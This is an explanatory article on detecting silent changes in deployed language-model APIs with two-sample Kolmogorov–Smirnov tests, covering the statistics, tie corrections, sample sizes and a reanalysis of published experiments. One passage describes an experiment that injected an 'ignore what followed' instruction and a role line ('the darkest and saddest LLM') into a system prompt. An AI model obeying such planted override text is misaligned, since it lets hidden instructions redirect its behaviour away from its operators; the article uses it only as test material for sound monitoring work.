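# Detecting silent changes in a deployed AI model with two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

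## What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares and when it raises an alarm

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same source. It compares their entire distributions, so it can detect a change in variability even when the averages are the same. The data don't need to follow a bell curve or any other specific shape.

Users of a deployed AI model can use the test to look for silent changes, meaning changes in the model's behaviour, from any cause, that nobody told them about. They turn each output into a single number, the score, such as the output's length or a grader's mark. Scores collected before the suspected change form the reference sample, and scores collected now form the current sample. The test raises an alarm if the two samples differ by more than chance would readily produce. It does not determine whether the change behind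 an alarm is a regression, meaning that the model has become worse at something its users need.

### What can change behind an unchanged model name

Most software reaches a large language model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt addressed to a named model and returns text. The provider can change what runs under that name. It can train the model further, which alters its weights (the numbers learned in training), or quantize the weights, storing them at lower precision to save money. It can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add in *API-TAIL* that providers choose default settings for how much randomness to allow in the wording, which unlikely words to cut off and how heavily to penalise repetition, usually without documenting any of these choices.

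Some of these changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that year, which degraded Claude's answers and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

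The software that runs a model can also change its output, even when the weights stay the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models through five serving engines and a reference implementation, holding weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware constant. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored between 61.87 and 78.47 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the engine. On a set of science questions, one engine shortened the same model's answers by more than 9,000 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another model, Qwen3 4B, varied by only 0.38 points on the mathematics problems, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Much smaller software changes can also alter the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), switching the attention backend, one component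 inside a single engine, changed the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

It is harder to establish how often this happens to paying users, because providers seldom confirm changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two companies never answered and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, but they amount to a little under one per endpoint per year.

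### Why a statistical test is needed

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a different answer does not by itself show that the model has changed. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. Setting it to zero removes this randomness, but answers can still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic for any one of them. Two successive requests may also run on different hardware. A single different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

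Two samples of outputs from an unchanged model will differ, so the monitor has to test whether they differ by more than ordinary variation explains. The sources of that variation can be hard to separate by eye. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) attributes roughly 39 percent of the variability practitioners see out of the box to the serving software, and the rest to random sampling and differing default settings.

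The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so the reference scores and the current scores come from the same distribution. A distribution describes how likely each possible score is. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed. A small p-value means that an unchanged model would rarely produce such a difference. The test does not give the probability that the model is unchanged, although the p-value is easy to misread that way.

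The test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, conventionally 5 percent. The monitor's false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the model has not changed, and its power is the probability of an alarm when the model has changed by a stated amount. Judging a monitor requires both numbers because, as Mei and colleagues point out, a monitor that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero. For a given number of outputs, a stricter level reduces both false alarms and power.

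Scores are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each one is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die.

### Working out the observed gap by hand

Suppose that a monitor has recorded the lengths, in words, of five responses from last month and five from today.

Reference sample: 180, 210, 240, 260, 310.
Current sample: 120, 150, 190, 200, 250.

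The average response length has dropped by about a quarter, from 240 words to 182. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two samples' empirical distribution functions rather than their averages. For each value, a sample's function gives the share of the sample at or below that value. At 200 words, the reference function is 0.2, because one of the five reference responses has 200 words or fewer, while the current function is 0.8. The table goes through all ten lengths in order.

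| Length | Comes from | Reference share at or below | Current share at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | current | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 150 | current | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 180 | reference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 190 | current | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 200 | current | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 210 | reference | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 240 | reference | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 250 | current | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
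| 260 | reference | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 310 | reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The largest gap is 0.6, at 200 words. This observed gap, D, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. On a graph, each empirical distribution function is a staircase rising from 0 to 1, and D is the greatest vertical distance between the two staircases. Each staircase is flat between recorded scores, so we only need to check the recorded scores, as NIST's *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample* specifies. If F is the reference function and G is the current one, then D = max |F(x) − G(x)| over all values x.

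According to *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test* (Hodges, 1958), Nikolai Smirnov proposed the two-sample test in 1939. He modelled it on Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 test, which compares a single sample with a distribution specified in advance.

With samples this small, we can work out how unusual a gap of 0.6 is by counting. If the model has not changed, the labels "reference" and "current" are arbitrary, and all 252 ways of assigning five of each to the ten ranked positions are equally likely. Of these, 90 produce a gap of 0.6 or more, so the p-value is 90/252, or about 0.36. An unchanged model would therefore show a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. Even a gap of 0.8 has a p-value of 0.08. With five responses on each side, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if every current response is shorter than every reference response, or every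 one is longer.

The example also shows why one must distinguish the observed gap, D, from the true gap, Δ, which is the same distance between the two underlying distributions. If the model is unchanged, Δ is zero, but without tied scores D is always above zero, and with five responses per side it reaches 0.4 or more in 87 percent of comparisons by chance.

### The large-sample rule

Counting gets laborious as samples grow, and software takes over. SciPy, a widely used Python library, attempts an exact p-value by default when both samples have fewer than 10,000 scores. For planning a monitor, though, a simple approximation is more useful. With n reference scores and m current scores, the test raises an alarm at the 5 percent level when

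D > 1.358 · √(1/n + 1/m).

The right-hand side is the critical value. The square root accounts for sampling noise, which shrinks as the samples grow. The constant 1.358 follows from the chosen false-alarm rate in three steps.

First, divide D by √(1/n + 1/m) and call the result M. This rescaling puts samples of all sizes on a common footing. Second, for large samples from the same continuous distribution, the probability that M reaches some value x or more approaches an infinite series:

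2e^(−2x²) − 2e^(−8x²) + 2e^(−18x²) − …

The third step is to drop every term after the first, set 2e^(−2x²) equal to the desired false-alarm rate α, and solve for x. This gives x = √(−ln(α/2)/2), which for α = 0.05 is 1.358. The dropped terms barely change the result. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, calculate that the full series at this x comes to 0.04999922 instead of 0.05.

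For α = 0.01 the same formula gives a constant of 1.628. With equal samples the critical values are as follows.

| Scores in each sample | Alarm at 5% level if D exceeds | Alarm at 1% level if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

With two samples of 1,000 response lengths, the test would raise an alarm at the 5 percent level if 50 percent of reference responses but 57 percent of current ones were at or below a certain length. A gap of 5 percentage points would not be enough, unless the gap was wider at some other length.

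The approximation is good at these sizes. Wei and Dudley proved that for two samples of equal size, with at least 458 scores each, the false-alarm rate never exceeds the value given by the single-term formula. With smaller samples it can exceed that value slightly. At 100 scores per sample, their bound on the excess is about 0.3 percent of the nominal rate, so a nominal 5 percent could become at most about 5.01 percent.

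With small samples, D can take only a few values, so the p-value moves in jumps. MIT's course notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) give 3.35 percent as the largest achievable p-value under 5 percent with 20 scores on each side. A test at the nominal 5 percent level therefore raises false alarms only 3.35 percent of the time, but it loses some power. Hodges found that for two samples of 12, the large-sample p-value was off by 9 to 23 percent of the exact value, and that adding one observation to one of the samples raised the error to between 38 and 180 percent. The manual for the statistics package Stata describes this large-sample approximation as too conservative below 50 observations. The exact p-value is therefore the better choice for comparing a few dozen outputs.

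### Why the shape of the distribution does not matter

The same constant works for response lengths, grader's marks and any other score because D depends only on the order of the reference and current scores when they are ranked together. Taking the logarithm of every length in the worked example, or rescaling the lengths in any other way that keeps their order, would leave every share in the table unchanged.

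If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, each score can be replaced by its percentile in that distribution without changing the order of the scores. The percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution, so the same critical value works for every continuous distribution. A monitor can therefore use the test without knowing or modelling how long a model's answers tend to be.

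This freedom concerns shape only. The 5 percent false-alarm rate still rests on four assumptions:

- The scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero. Word counts and marks out of five break this assumption. The MIT notes prove that ties can only make D smaller in distribution when nothing has changed, so the rule errs towards silence: fewer false alarms than advertised, and usually less power.
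- The scores are independent draws, both within each sample and between the two. Ten answers from one long conversation tend to resemble each other, and they carry less information than ten unrelated answers. A rule that counts them as ten will tend to raise too many false alarms.
- Each sample comes from one unchanging distribution. If users ask for essays during the week and for recipes at the weekend, response lengths will shift with the calendar, and the test can raise an alarm while the model stays exactly as it was.
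- The monitor runs a single test, with the score, the sample sizes and the level all fixed beforehand. Someone who checks every day, or tries several scores and reports the most striking, gives chance several opportunities to produce an alarm.

Ordinary monitoring strains all four, the last one most obviously, since the whole point of a monitor is to keep looking.

### What it means when no alarm sounds

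The absence of an alarm does not show that the model is unchanged. In an example with a p-value of 0.54, the SciPy documentation uses the conventional wording "we cannot reject the null hypothesis" rather than accepting the hypothesis.

A worked example from NIST shows the difference, because there the right answer is known. It draws 62 numbers from one bell curve and 45 from another with the same centre but less than half the spread. The two distributions plainly differ. The observed gap is 0.244, the critical value at the 5 percent level is 0.266, and the test stays silent. (The program's printout labels this result "ACCEPT", which is exactly the reading to avoid.)

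Even when the test raises no alarm, one can roughly bound the true gap. Pascal Massart's 1990 inequality bounds how far a single sample's staircase is likely to stray from its underlying distribution. For two samples of 1,000 independent scores each, it implies with at least 95 percent confidence that the true gap is within about 0.094 of the observed one. An observed gap of 0.05 would raise no alarm, yet it would be compatible with a true gap of up to 0.14. More data narrows this range, and MIT's notes prove that as both samples grow without limit, the test will detect any true gap, however small.

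No amount of data helps, however, when the change does not alter the distribution of scores. A test on answer length, for example, cannot detect that a model has started giving wrong answers if they are as long as its old correct ones. Even methods designed for one specific kind of change can miss some cases. Mei and colleagues built a detector, unrelated to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It caught most substitutes reliably. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform and writing long answers, the detector raised an alarm at most 7 percent of the time, even when a quarter of the requests went to the substitute.

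## Choosing the number to compute from each output

The test can detect a change in the model only if the change alters the distribution of scores computed from the outputs, so the changes a monitor can detect depend on the score chosen. For example, output length is usually unrelated to factual errors, so a test on length may miss an increase in them.

Changes can also cancel out. Suppose an update makes a model's answers to coding questions longer and its answers to history questions shorter, so that the two groups swap lengths. Users would notice, but the distribution of all the lengths together would stay the same.

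Whichever score is used, the true gap, Δ, can't exceed the share of answers that an update alters. If an update alters 2 percent of the answers, at most 2 percent of the scores can cross any given value, so Δ is at most 0.02. It reaches 0.02 only if all the altered scores cross the same value in the same direction. The best score for a monitor comes close to this limit for the changes its users care about.

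### What each score can reveal

| Score | Changes it can reveal | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | Longer or terser answers, answers that break off early | Wrong answers of the usual length |
| Sentiment | A warmer or gloomier tone | Errors in facts, code or arithmetic |
| Perplexity under a second model | Garbled, repetitive or unusual wording | Errors in fluent, ordinary prose |
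| Refusal (yes or no) | More or fewer declined requests | Anything about the answers the model does give |
| Grader's mark | A decline in the qualities the grader assesses | Qualities the grader ignores or misjudges |
| One-dimensional embedding summary | Some shifts in topic or meaning | Shifts that the summary flattens |

Length takes almost no computation, and its definition never changes. Sentiment takes only slightly more computation. VADER, a widely used program, looks up each word in a dictionary of emotional weights, applies five rules and returns a score from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

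Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's N tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens. A second model scores the deployed model's outputs and has to stay frozen, or the test will flag its updates as changes in the deployed model. Perplexity also takes far more computing than counting words, so in *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) looked for scores that need less.

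A grader's score comes closest to what users care about. But the grader is often another language model, and if it runs behind an API, it can change silently too. Testers can address this by keeping the reference outputs and having the current grader score them again at each check, so that the same grader scores both samples.

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The test needs a single number per output, so the monitor has to reduce each list to one, for instance by measuring its distance from the average reference output. Both samples must be reduced in the same way, because separately fitted scales would not be comparable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes another approach and judges outputs against a reference model that the tester fully controls.

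### Scores with only a few values

Refusals and marks out of five produce many ties, which make the standard critical value too strict. That value allows for chance gaps anywhere along a continuous range, but a yes-or-no score leaves only one possible gap between the two empirical distribution functions, so D is the difference between the two refusal rates.

Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of requests and the monitor compares two samples of 1,000. The standard rule raises an alarm only if the refusal rates differ by more than 6.1 percentage points, but when the model hasn't changed, chance produces a difference of more than about 2 points only 5 percent of the time. If the true refusal rate rose from 5 to 8 percent, the standard rule would detect the rise about 0.3 percent of the time, while a rule with an actual false-alarm rate of 5 percent would detect it about 75 percent of the time.

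Marks out of five are little better. If a grader gives 5 percent of answers a 1, 10 percent a 2, 20 percent a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 25 percent a 5, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent raises false alarms only about 0.6 percent of the time. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions* (Arnold and Emerson, 2011) gives an example from Kolmogorov's original one-sample test. When three observations all equal 1 and are tested against equal chances of 1, 2 and 3, the standard formula returns a p-value of 0.139, while the exact value is 0.074.

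The problem shrinks as the number of possible values grows. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests* (Reinhart, Ventura and Athey, 2015) used the test to look for radioactive sources with a detector that sorted gamma rays into 4,096 energy bins. In simulations with no source present, 5 percent of the p-values fell below 0.067 instead of 0.05. Word counts, which can take hundreds of values, should likewise need only a small correction.

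A permutation test restores the intended false-alarm rate. It applies the counting argument from the five-response example to samples too large for a complete count:

1. Compute D for the two real samples.
2. Pool all the scores, shuffle them and deal them into two new samples of the original sizes.
3. Compute D again, and repeat the shuffle at least 1,000 times.
4. Count the shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

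If 30 of 999 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031. The method works because the shuffled samples contain the same tied values as the real ones. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) recommends it for small samples and for scores that are not continuous. When D can take only a few values, the false-alarm rate may still be somewhat below 5 percent. *Exact Nonparametric Two-Sample Homogeneity Tests for Possibly Discrete Distributions* (Dufour and Farhat, 2001) removes this shortfall by breaking ties between the real and shuffled gaps at random.

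Permutation appears to have few drawbacks. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) proves that the permutation test has a power guarantee similar to that of the standard test. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values …*, prove that the permutation test's critical value converges to the correct one as the samples grow, for any distribution, including mixed ones. A sentiment score that varies smoothly but is exactly zero for many neutral texts has a mixed distribution. They also provide software that computes the permutation p-value exactly, without shuffling.

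According to R Documentation's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests*, the standard function in the statistics language R handles ties exactly by default only when the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000, a limit that two samples of 100 already reach. At or above that limit, the function uses the large-sample formula unless the user asks for simulated p-values.

Permutation corrects only for ties. When Reinhart and colleagues compared real readings from one day to the next, dividing their site into squares 100 metres wide, the standard test raised alarms in 11.6 percent of comparisons and the permutation test in 13.3 percent. Squares that large included areas with different natural radiation, so the samples did differ. The researchers kept the standard test, partly because its excess strictness offset some of the unwanted alarms. Those two errors won't reliably cancel in a monitoring system,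 so it is better to use permutation and deal with shifts in the data directly.

### An earlier use on image classifiers

Researchers used this method to test the outputs of other machine-learning models before they applied it to language models. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wanted to detect automatically when the images reaching a classifier no longer resembled its training images. They added noise to images, rotated them or removed some, and compared several ways of reducing each image to fewer numbers before testing.

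The best method overall used the classifier's own output, a list of ten probabilities, one for each category of image. It ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability and corrected for running ten tests. It detected 47 percent of all the simulated shifts with 100 images and 79 percent with 10,000. Tests on the raw pixels detected 36 and 72 percent. The best method detected fewer of the shifts that affected only a tenth of the images, 25 percent with 100 images and 66 percent with 10,000.

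The classifier in these experiments stayed the same while its inputs changed, whereas a monitor for silent changes looks for a change in the model while the inputs stay the same. The approach still applies, because a frozen text classifier can score a language model's outputs. The results also support using the classifier's probabilities rather than its single chosen category, since tests on the chosen category with 100 images detected only 22 percent of the shifts. A monitor for refusals could therefore score each answer by a classifier's probability that it is a refusal, which would also remove most of the ties.

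Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that one could easily construct a shift that left the reduced numbers unchanged, but they speculated that such shifts would be very rare unless someone was trying to evade the test. Their guess is more plausible for ten probabilities from a trained classifier than for a single word count. Their method also flagged a difference that did not harm the classifier. It detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

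Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, found that Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on classifier outputs also worked well on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied image collection. However, each check had to process the whole reference sample again, which made it slow. They proposed a method that summarises the reference sample once, as limits on how often the classifier's confidence should exceed certain thresholds, and raises an alarm when new data fall outside those limits. They report that it detected shifts more reliably and ran about 100,000 times faster. It needs access to the model's final layers, which most API users don't have.

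### The test applied to language models

Dima and colleagues ran the test on text from five OpenAI models. The four older ones ranged from text-ada-001, with 350 million parameters, to text-davinci-003, with 175 billion. The fifth, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, replaced all four. The researchers asked each model for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets on a fixed list of topics, at a temperature of 1, and collected 22,000 texts per model. They computed a dozen scores for each text, including its word count, its sentiment and its perplexity under GPT-2, an older, much smaller language model.

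As a check, they split each model's texts into two halves of 11,000 and compared the perplexities. The observed gaps ran from 0.008 to 0.015, and none raised an alarm. Comparisons between neighbouring models in the series gave far larger gaps:

| Models compared (22,000 texts each) | Observed gap in perplexity |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001 | 0.516 |
| text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 | 0.217 |
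| text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003 | 0.183 |
| text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.365 |

The critical value for an alarm at this sample size is about 0.013, and even the smallest of these gaps was about 14 times that.

Simple scores did as well as elaborate ones. With 8,800 texts per sample, word count, the share of words longer than six letters, sentiment, perplexity and one measure of vocabulary diversity all clearly separated the different models. So did the scores for analytical style and emotional tone from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Four other scores failed to separate some pairs of models: the frequency of common verbs, a readability formula, and LIWC's measures of authenticity and social status. The readability and status scores became reliable with larger samples, but verb frequency remained unreliable even with 22,000 texts.

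These differences were easy to detect, though, because the models differed greatly in size or training, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote more than two and a half times as much text as text-davinci-003 for the same prompts. The results show that the test can detect when a provider swaps one model for another, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect a small update to the same model.

A second experiment more closely resembled a subtle silent change. The researchers had Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, write 3,000 short book reviews under an ordinary system prompt. For another 3,000, they added an instruction to ignore what followed, then the sentence "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." For a third set, they replaced "darkest and saddest" with "brightest and happiest." The reviews looked much the same to a reader, but their sentiment scores differed.

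| System prompt | Mean sentiment | Standard deviation | p-value against the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 0.532 | – |
| With the "saddest" line | 0.420 | 0.614 | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| With the "happiest" line | 0.480 | 0.560 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The "happiest" and "saddest" lines both made the reviews gloomier. The test correctly detected a change in each case, but anyone who guessed the hidden instruction from the direction of the shift would have got the "happiest" one wrong. The p-values imply observed gaps of about 0.14 in both cases, even though the "saddest" line moved the mean more than 1.5 times as far as the "happiest" one. The experiment didn't include reviews written with a neutral extra line, so it can't show whether the emotional words mattered or whether any added sentence would have had a similar effect.

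### What the mixture results show

A provider might switch models while a monitor is still collecting its sample. To see how small a difference the test could detect, Dima and colleagues started with texts from text-davinci-003 and replaced them, a fixed percentage at a time, with texts from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. At each step they compared the collection before and after the replacement. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that raised an alarm.

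| Score | Texts per sample | 10% replaced | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 11,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Word count | 22,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 11,000 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 22,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding summary | 11,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding summary | 22,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
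| Share of long words | 11,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of long words | 22,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word count worked best, as expected, since the newer model wrote much more. The share of long words detected none of these replacements, although it had separated whole models well. Testing every score, with a correction for the number of tests, worked nearly as well as word count, and the researchers didn't have to pick the best score in advance.

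The researchers interpret the percentages as probabilities of detection and conclude that word count can consistently detect a 3 percent difference. But the percentage falls from 97 at 3 percent replacement to zero at 2 percent, which is too abrupt for a probability of detection. With freshly collected samples, chance variation would put some 2 percent cases above the critical value and some 3 percent cases below it.

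The sampling scheme explains the jump. A figure caption says the compared samples were "drawn independently" but also that they overlap, and the main text describes replacing part of a collection while keeping the rest. The perplexity results, from samples of 22,000, resolve this inconsistency. If two samples share all but a small fraction of their texts, the shared texts cancel out, and the observed gap should be close to that fraction times 0.365, the gap between the two models.

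| Share of newer model's texts in the two samples | Difference | Difference × 0.365 | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 1% | 1% | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 1% and 5% | 4% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 90% and 95% | 5% | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 95% and 99% | 4% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 99% and 100% | 1% | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The match is too close for the samples to be independent. Two independent samples of 22,000 texts from an unchanged model would typically show a gap of about 0.008 by chance, and a gap as small as 0.003 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. The reported p-value of 1.000 for that gap is a result of the shared texts.

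The same arithmetic explains the word-count results. With 11,000 texts per sample, the critical value is 0.0183. If 3 percent of the texts differ, an alarm requires a gap of at least 0.61 between the texts removed and those inserted. If 2 percent differ, it requires 0.92, or 0.65 with 22,000 texts per sample. A word-count gap of about two-thirds between the two models fits all three results, because the test would then raise an alarm almost every time when the required gap is 0.61, most of the time when it is 0.65 and never when it is 0.92. The alarm rate drops from 97 percent to zero because the gap between the models is nearly fixed and the required gap rises above it. At 1 percent replacement, the required gap exceeds 1 at both sample sizes, so no score could have raised an alarm. The paper's discussion of its limitations covers the generic prompts and the focus on one family of models,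 but not the overlap.

The same problem occurs when a monitor compares sliding windows, such as the last 30 days with the 30 days ending yesterday. Most outputs would appear in both samples, so the test would not detect a gradual change.

Last month's outputs and today's have no texts in common, so the comparison is subject to the full chance variation between samples. With two separate samples of 11,000 texts and a gap of two-thirds between the models' word-count distributions, the test's power would be roughly 75 to 80 percent if 3 percent of the texts were replaced, 40 percent if 2 percent were, and 15 percent if 1 percent were.

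## How many outputs are needed to detect a small change

A monitor that compares too few outputs will miss most small changes, so it helps to work out the sample size before collecting outputs. For two samples of n scores each, with an alarm level of 5 percent and a target power of 80 percent (a common choice in experiments), the required n depends mainly on the true gap, Δ, and less on the shape of the change.

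The shape matters because power, unlike the false-alarm rate, depends on the distribution. *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (1965) explains that nobody can calculate power exactly in general, although a lower bound is possible. It is therefore useful to know both a sample size that guarantees 80 percent power and a smaller one that is usually enough.

### A sample size that guarantees 80 percent power

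At some score x, the two underlying distribution functions are Δ apart. The observed gap, D, is the largest observed difference at any score, so it is at least as large as the observed difference at x. If the observed difference at x exceeds the critical value, D does too, and the test raises an alarm. The probability that the observed difference at x exceeds the critical value is therefore a lower bound on the test's power.

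1. For two samples of n, the critical value is 1.358 · √(2/n), or 1.921/√n.
2. If the true share of scores at or below x is p, the share in a sample of n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/(4n). The difference between two independent shares has a variance of at most 1/(2n), so its standard deviation is at most √(1/(2n)), or 0.707/√n.
3. In large samples, the observed difference at x follows a bell curve centred on Δ. A bell curve has 80 percent of its area above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. The power is therefore at least 80 percent if Δ exceeds the critical value by 0.842 standard deviations, which means Δ ≥ 1.921/√n + 0.842 × 0.707/√n = 2.516/√n.
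4. Solving for n gives n = 6.33/Δ².

A true gap of 0.05 therefore needs about 2,530 outputs in each sample. Stricter requirements raise only the constant, to 8.0 for 90 percent power or to 8.4 for 80 percent power at the 1 percent alarm level.

Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, applied the same argument to a single sample tested against a known distribution. He called the result "a poor lower bound" on the test's power and expected the actual power to be much larger.

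Step 3 relies on the bell-curve approximation, which is good at these sample sizes. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) gives an inequality that limits how far D can stray from Δ and doesn't need that approximation. Planning with it takes about 14.8/Δ² outputs per sample, more than twice as many as Step 3, so it is an inefficient way to choose a sample size.

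Underwood and Paillusson's inequality is more useful after a test has detected no change. With 1,000 scores in each sample, it puts the true gap within 0.072 of the observed gap with at least 95 percent confidence, while Massart's inequality gives a wider margin of 0.094. They suspect that an even tighter bound exists, because in their preliminary calculations the observed gap D approached the true gap Δ faster when the distributions differed.

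### A smaller figure for smooth shifts

The guarantee counts only alarms at x, but the test checks every score. When a whole distribution shifts smoothly, the gap is almost as large at the scores around x, and each of them gives the test another chance to raise an alarm. For a bell curve that moves sideways, the power is near 80 percent when the true gap equals the critical value. Setting Δ = 1.921/√n gives

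n ≈ 3.69/Δ².

The lower bound on power is only 50 percent at this point, because the observed difference at x is equally likely to fall above or below the critical value.

Simulations support the approximation. In *A rank-based Cramér-von-Mises-type test for two samples*, Curry, Dang and Sang (2018) drew two samples of 50 from bell curves with the same spread but different centres, and repeated this 10,000 times for each distance between the centres. The table compares their results with the lower bound and also includes their results for the Wilcoxon test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one sample tends to rank higher.

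| Shift, in standard deviations | True gap | Guaranteed power | Simulated power, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Simulated power, Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.099 | 4% | 16% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 23% | 53% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 0.292 | 58% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.383 | 87% | 99% | 99.8% |

With samples of 50, the critical value is 0.272. A shift of about 0.69 standard deviations produces a true gap of that size. Interpolating between the simulated results gives a power of about 82 percent for that shift.

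The test can have a different power against other kinds of change with the same true gap. Birnbaum derived the highest and lowest possible power for a given gap in a one-sided version of the test that compares one sample with a known distribution. If the gap is wide at one score and shrinks quickly on either side, the neighbouring scores add few extra chances of detection, so the power is closer to the guaranteed figure. Someone who doesn't know what kind of change to expect should plan with 6.33/Δ².

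### Sample sizes for a shift in the average

People usually describe a change by how far the average moved, so it is useful to convert a shift into a gap. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and an update moves the curve by δ standard deviations without changing its shape. The gap is largest halfway between the old centre and the new one. That point lies δ/2 standard deviations above one centre and δ/2 below the other. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations, then

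Δ = Φ(δ/2) − Φ(−δ/2) = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1.

The table gives the number of outputs needed in each sample. The last column is for the t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages.

| Shift δ | True gap Δ | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, approximate | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, guaranteed | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 95 | 162 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 580 | 1,000 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 2,320 | 3,980 | 1,570 |
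| 0.05 | 0.020 | 9,300 | 15,900 | 6,300 |

Suppose response lengths roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 240 words and a standard deviation of 100. Detecting a 50-word change in the average takes about 95 responses per sample. Detecting a 10-word change takes about 2,320, and detecting a 5-word change takes about 9,300.

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many outputs, because sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of n. This inverse-square relationship holds for both tests in the table, so very small changes require very large samples with either test.

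These figures assume independent outputs and a single test. A monitor that tests every day needs a stricter threshold to control false alarms, so it also needs larger samples.

### Why the t-test needs fewer outputs, and what it misses

A similar calculation gives the t-test's sample size. The difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations of the scores. The test raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and 80 percent power requires a further 0.842. Setting δ = 2.802 · √(2/n) gives n = 15.7/δ². For small shifts of a bell curve, Δ is about 0.4δ, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov approximation becomes n ≈ 23.2/δ², nearly one and a half times as many outputs as the t-test needs.

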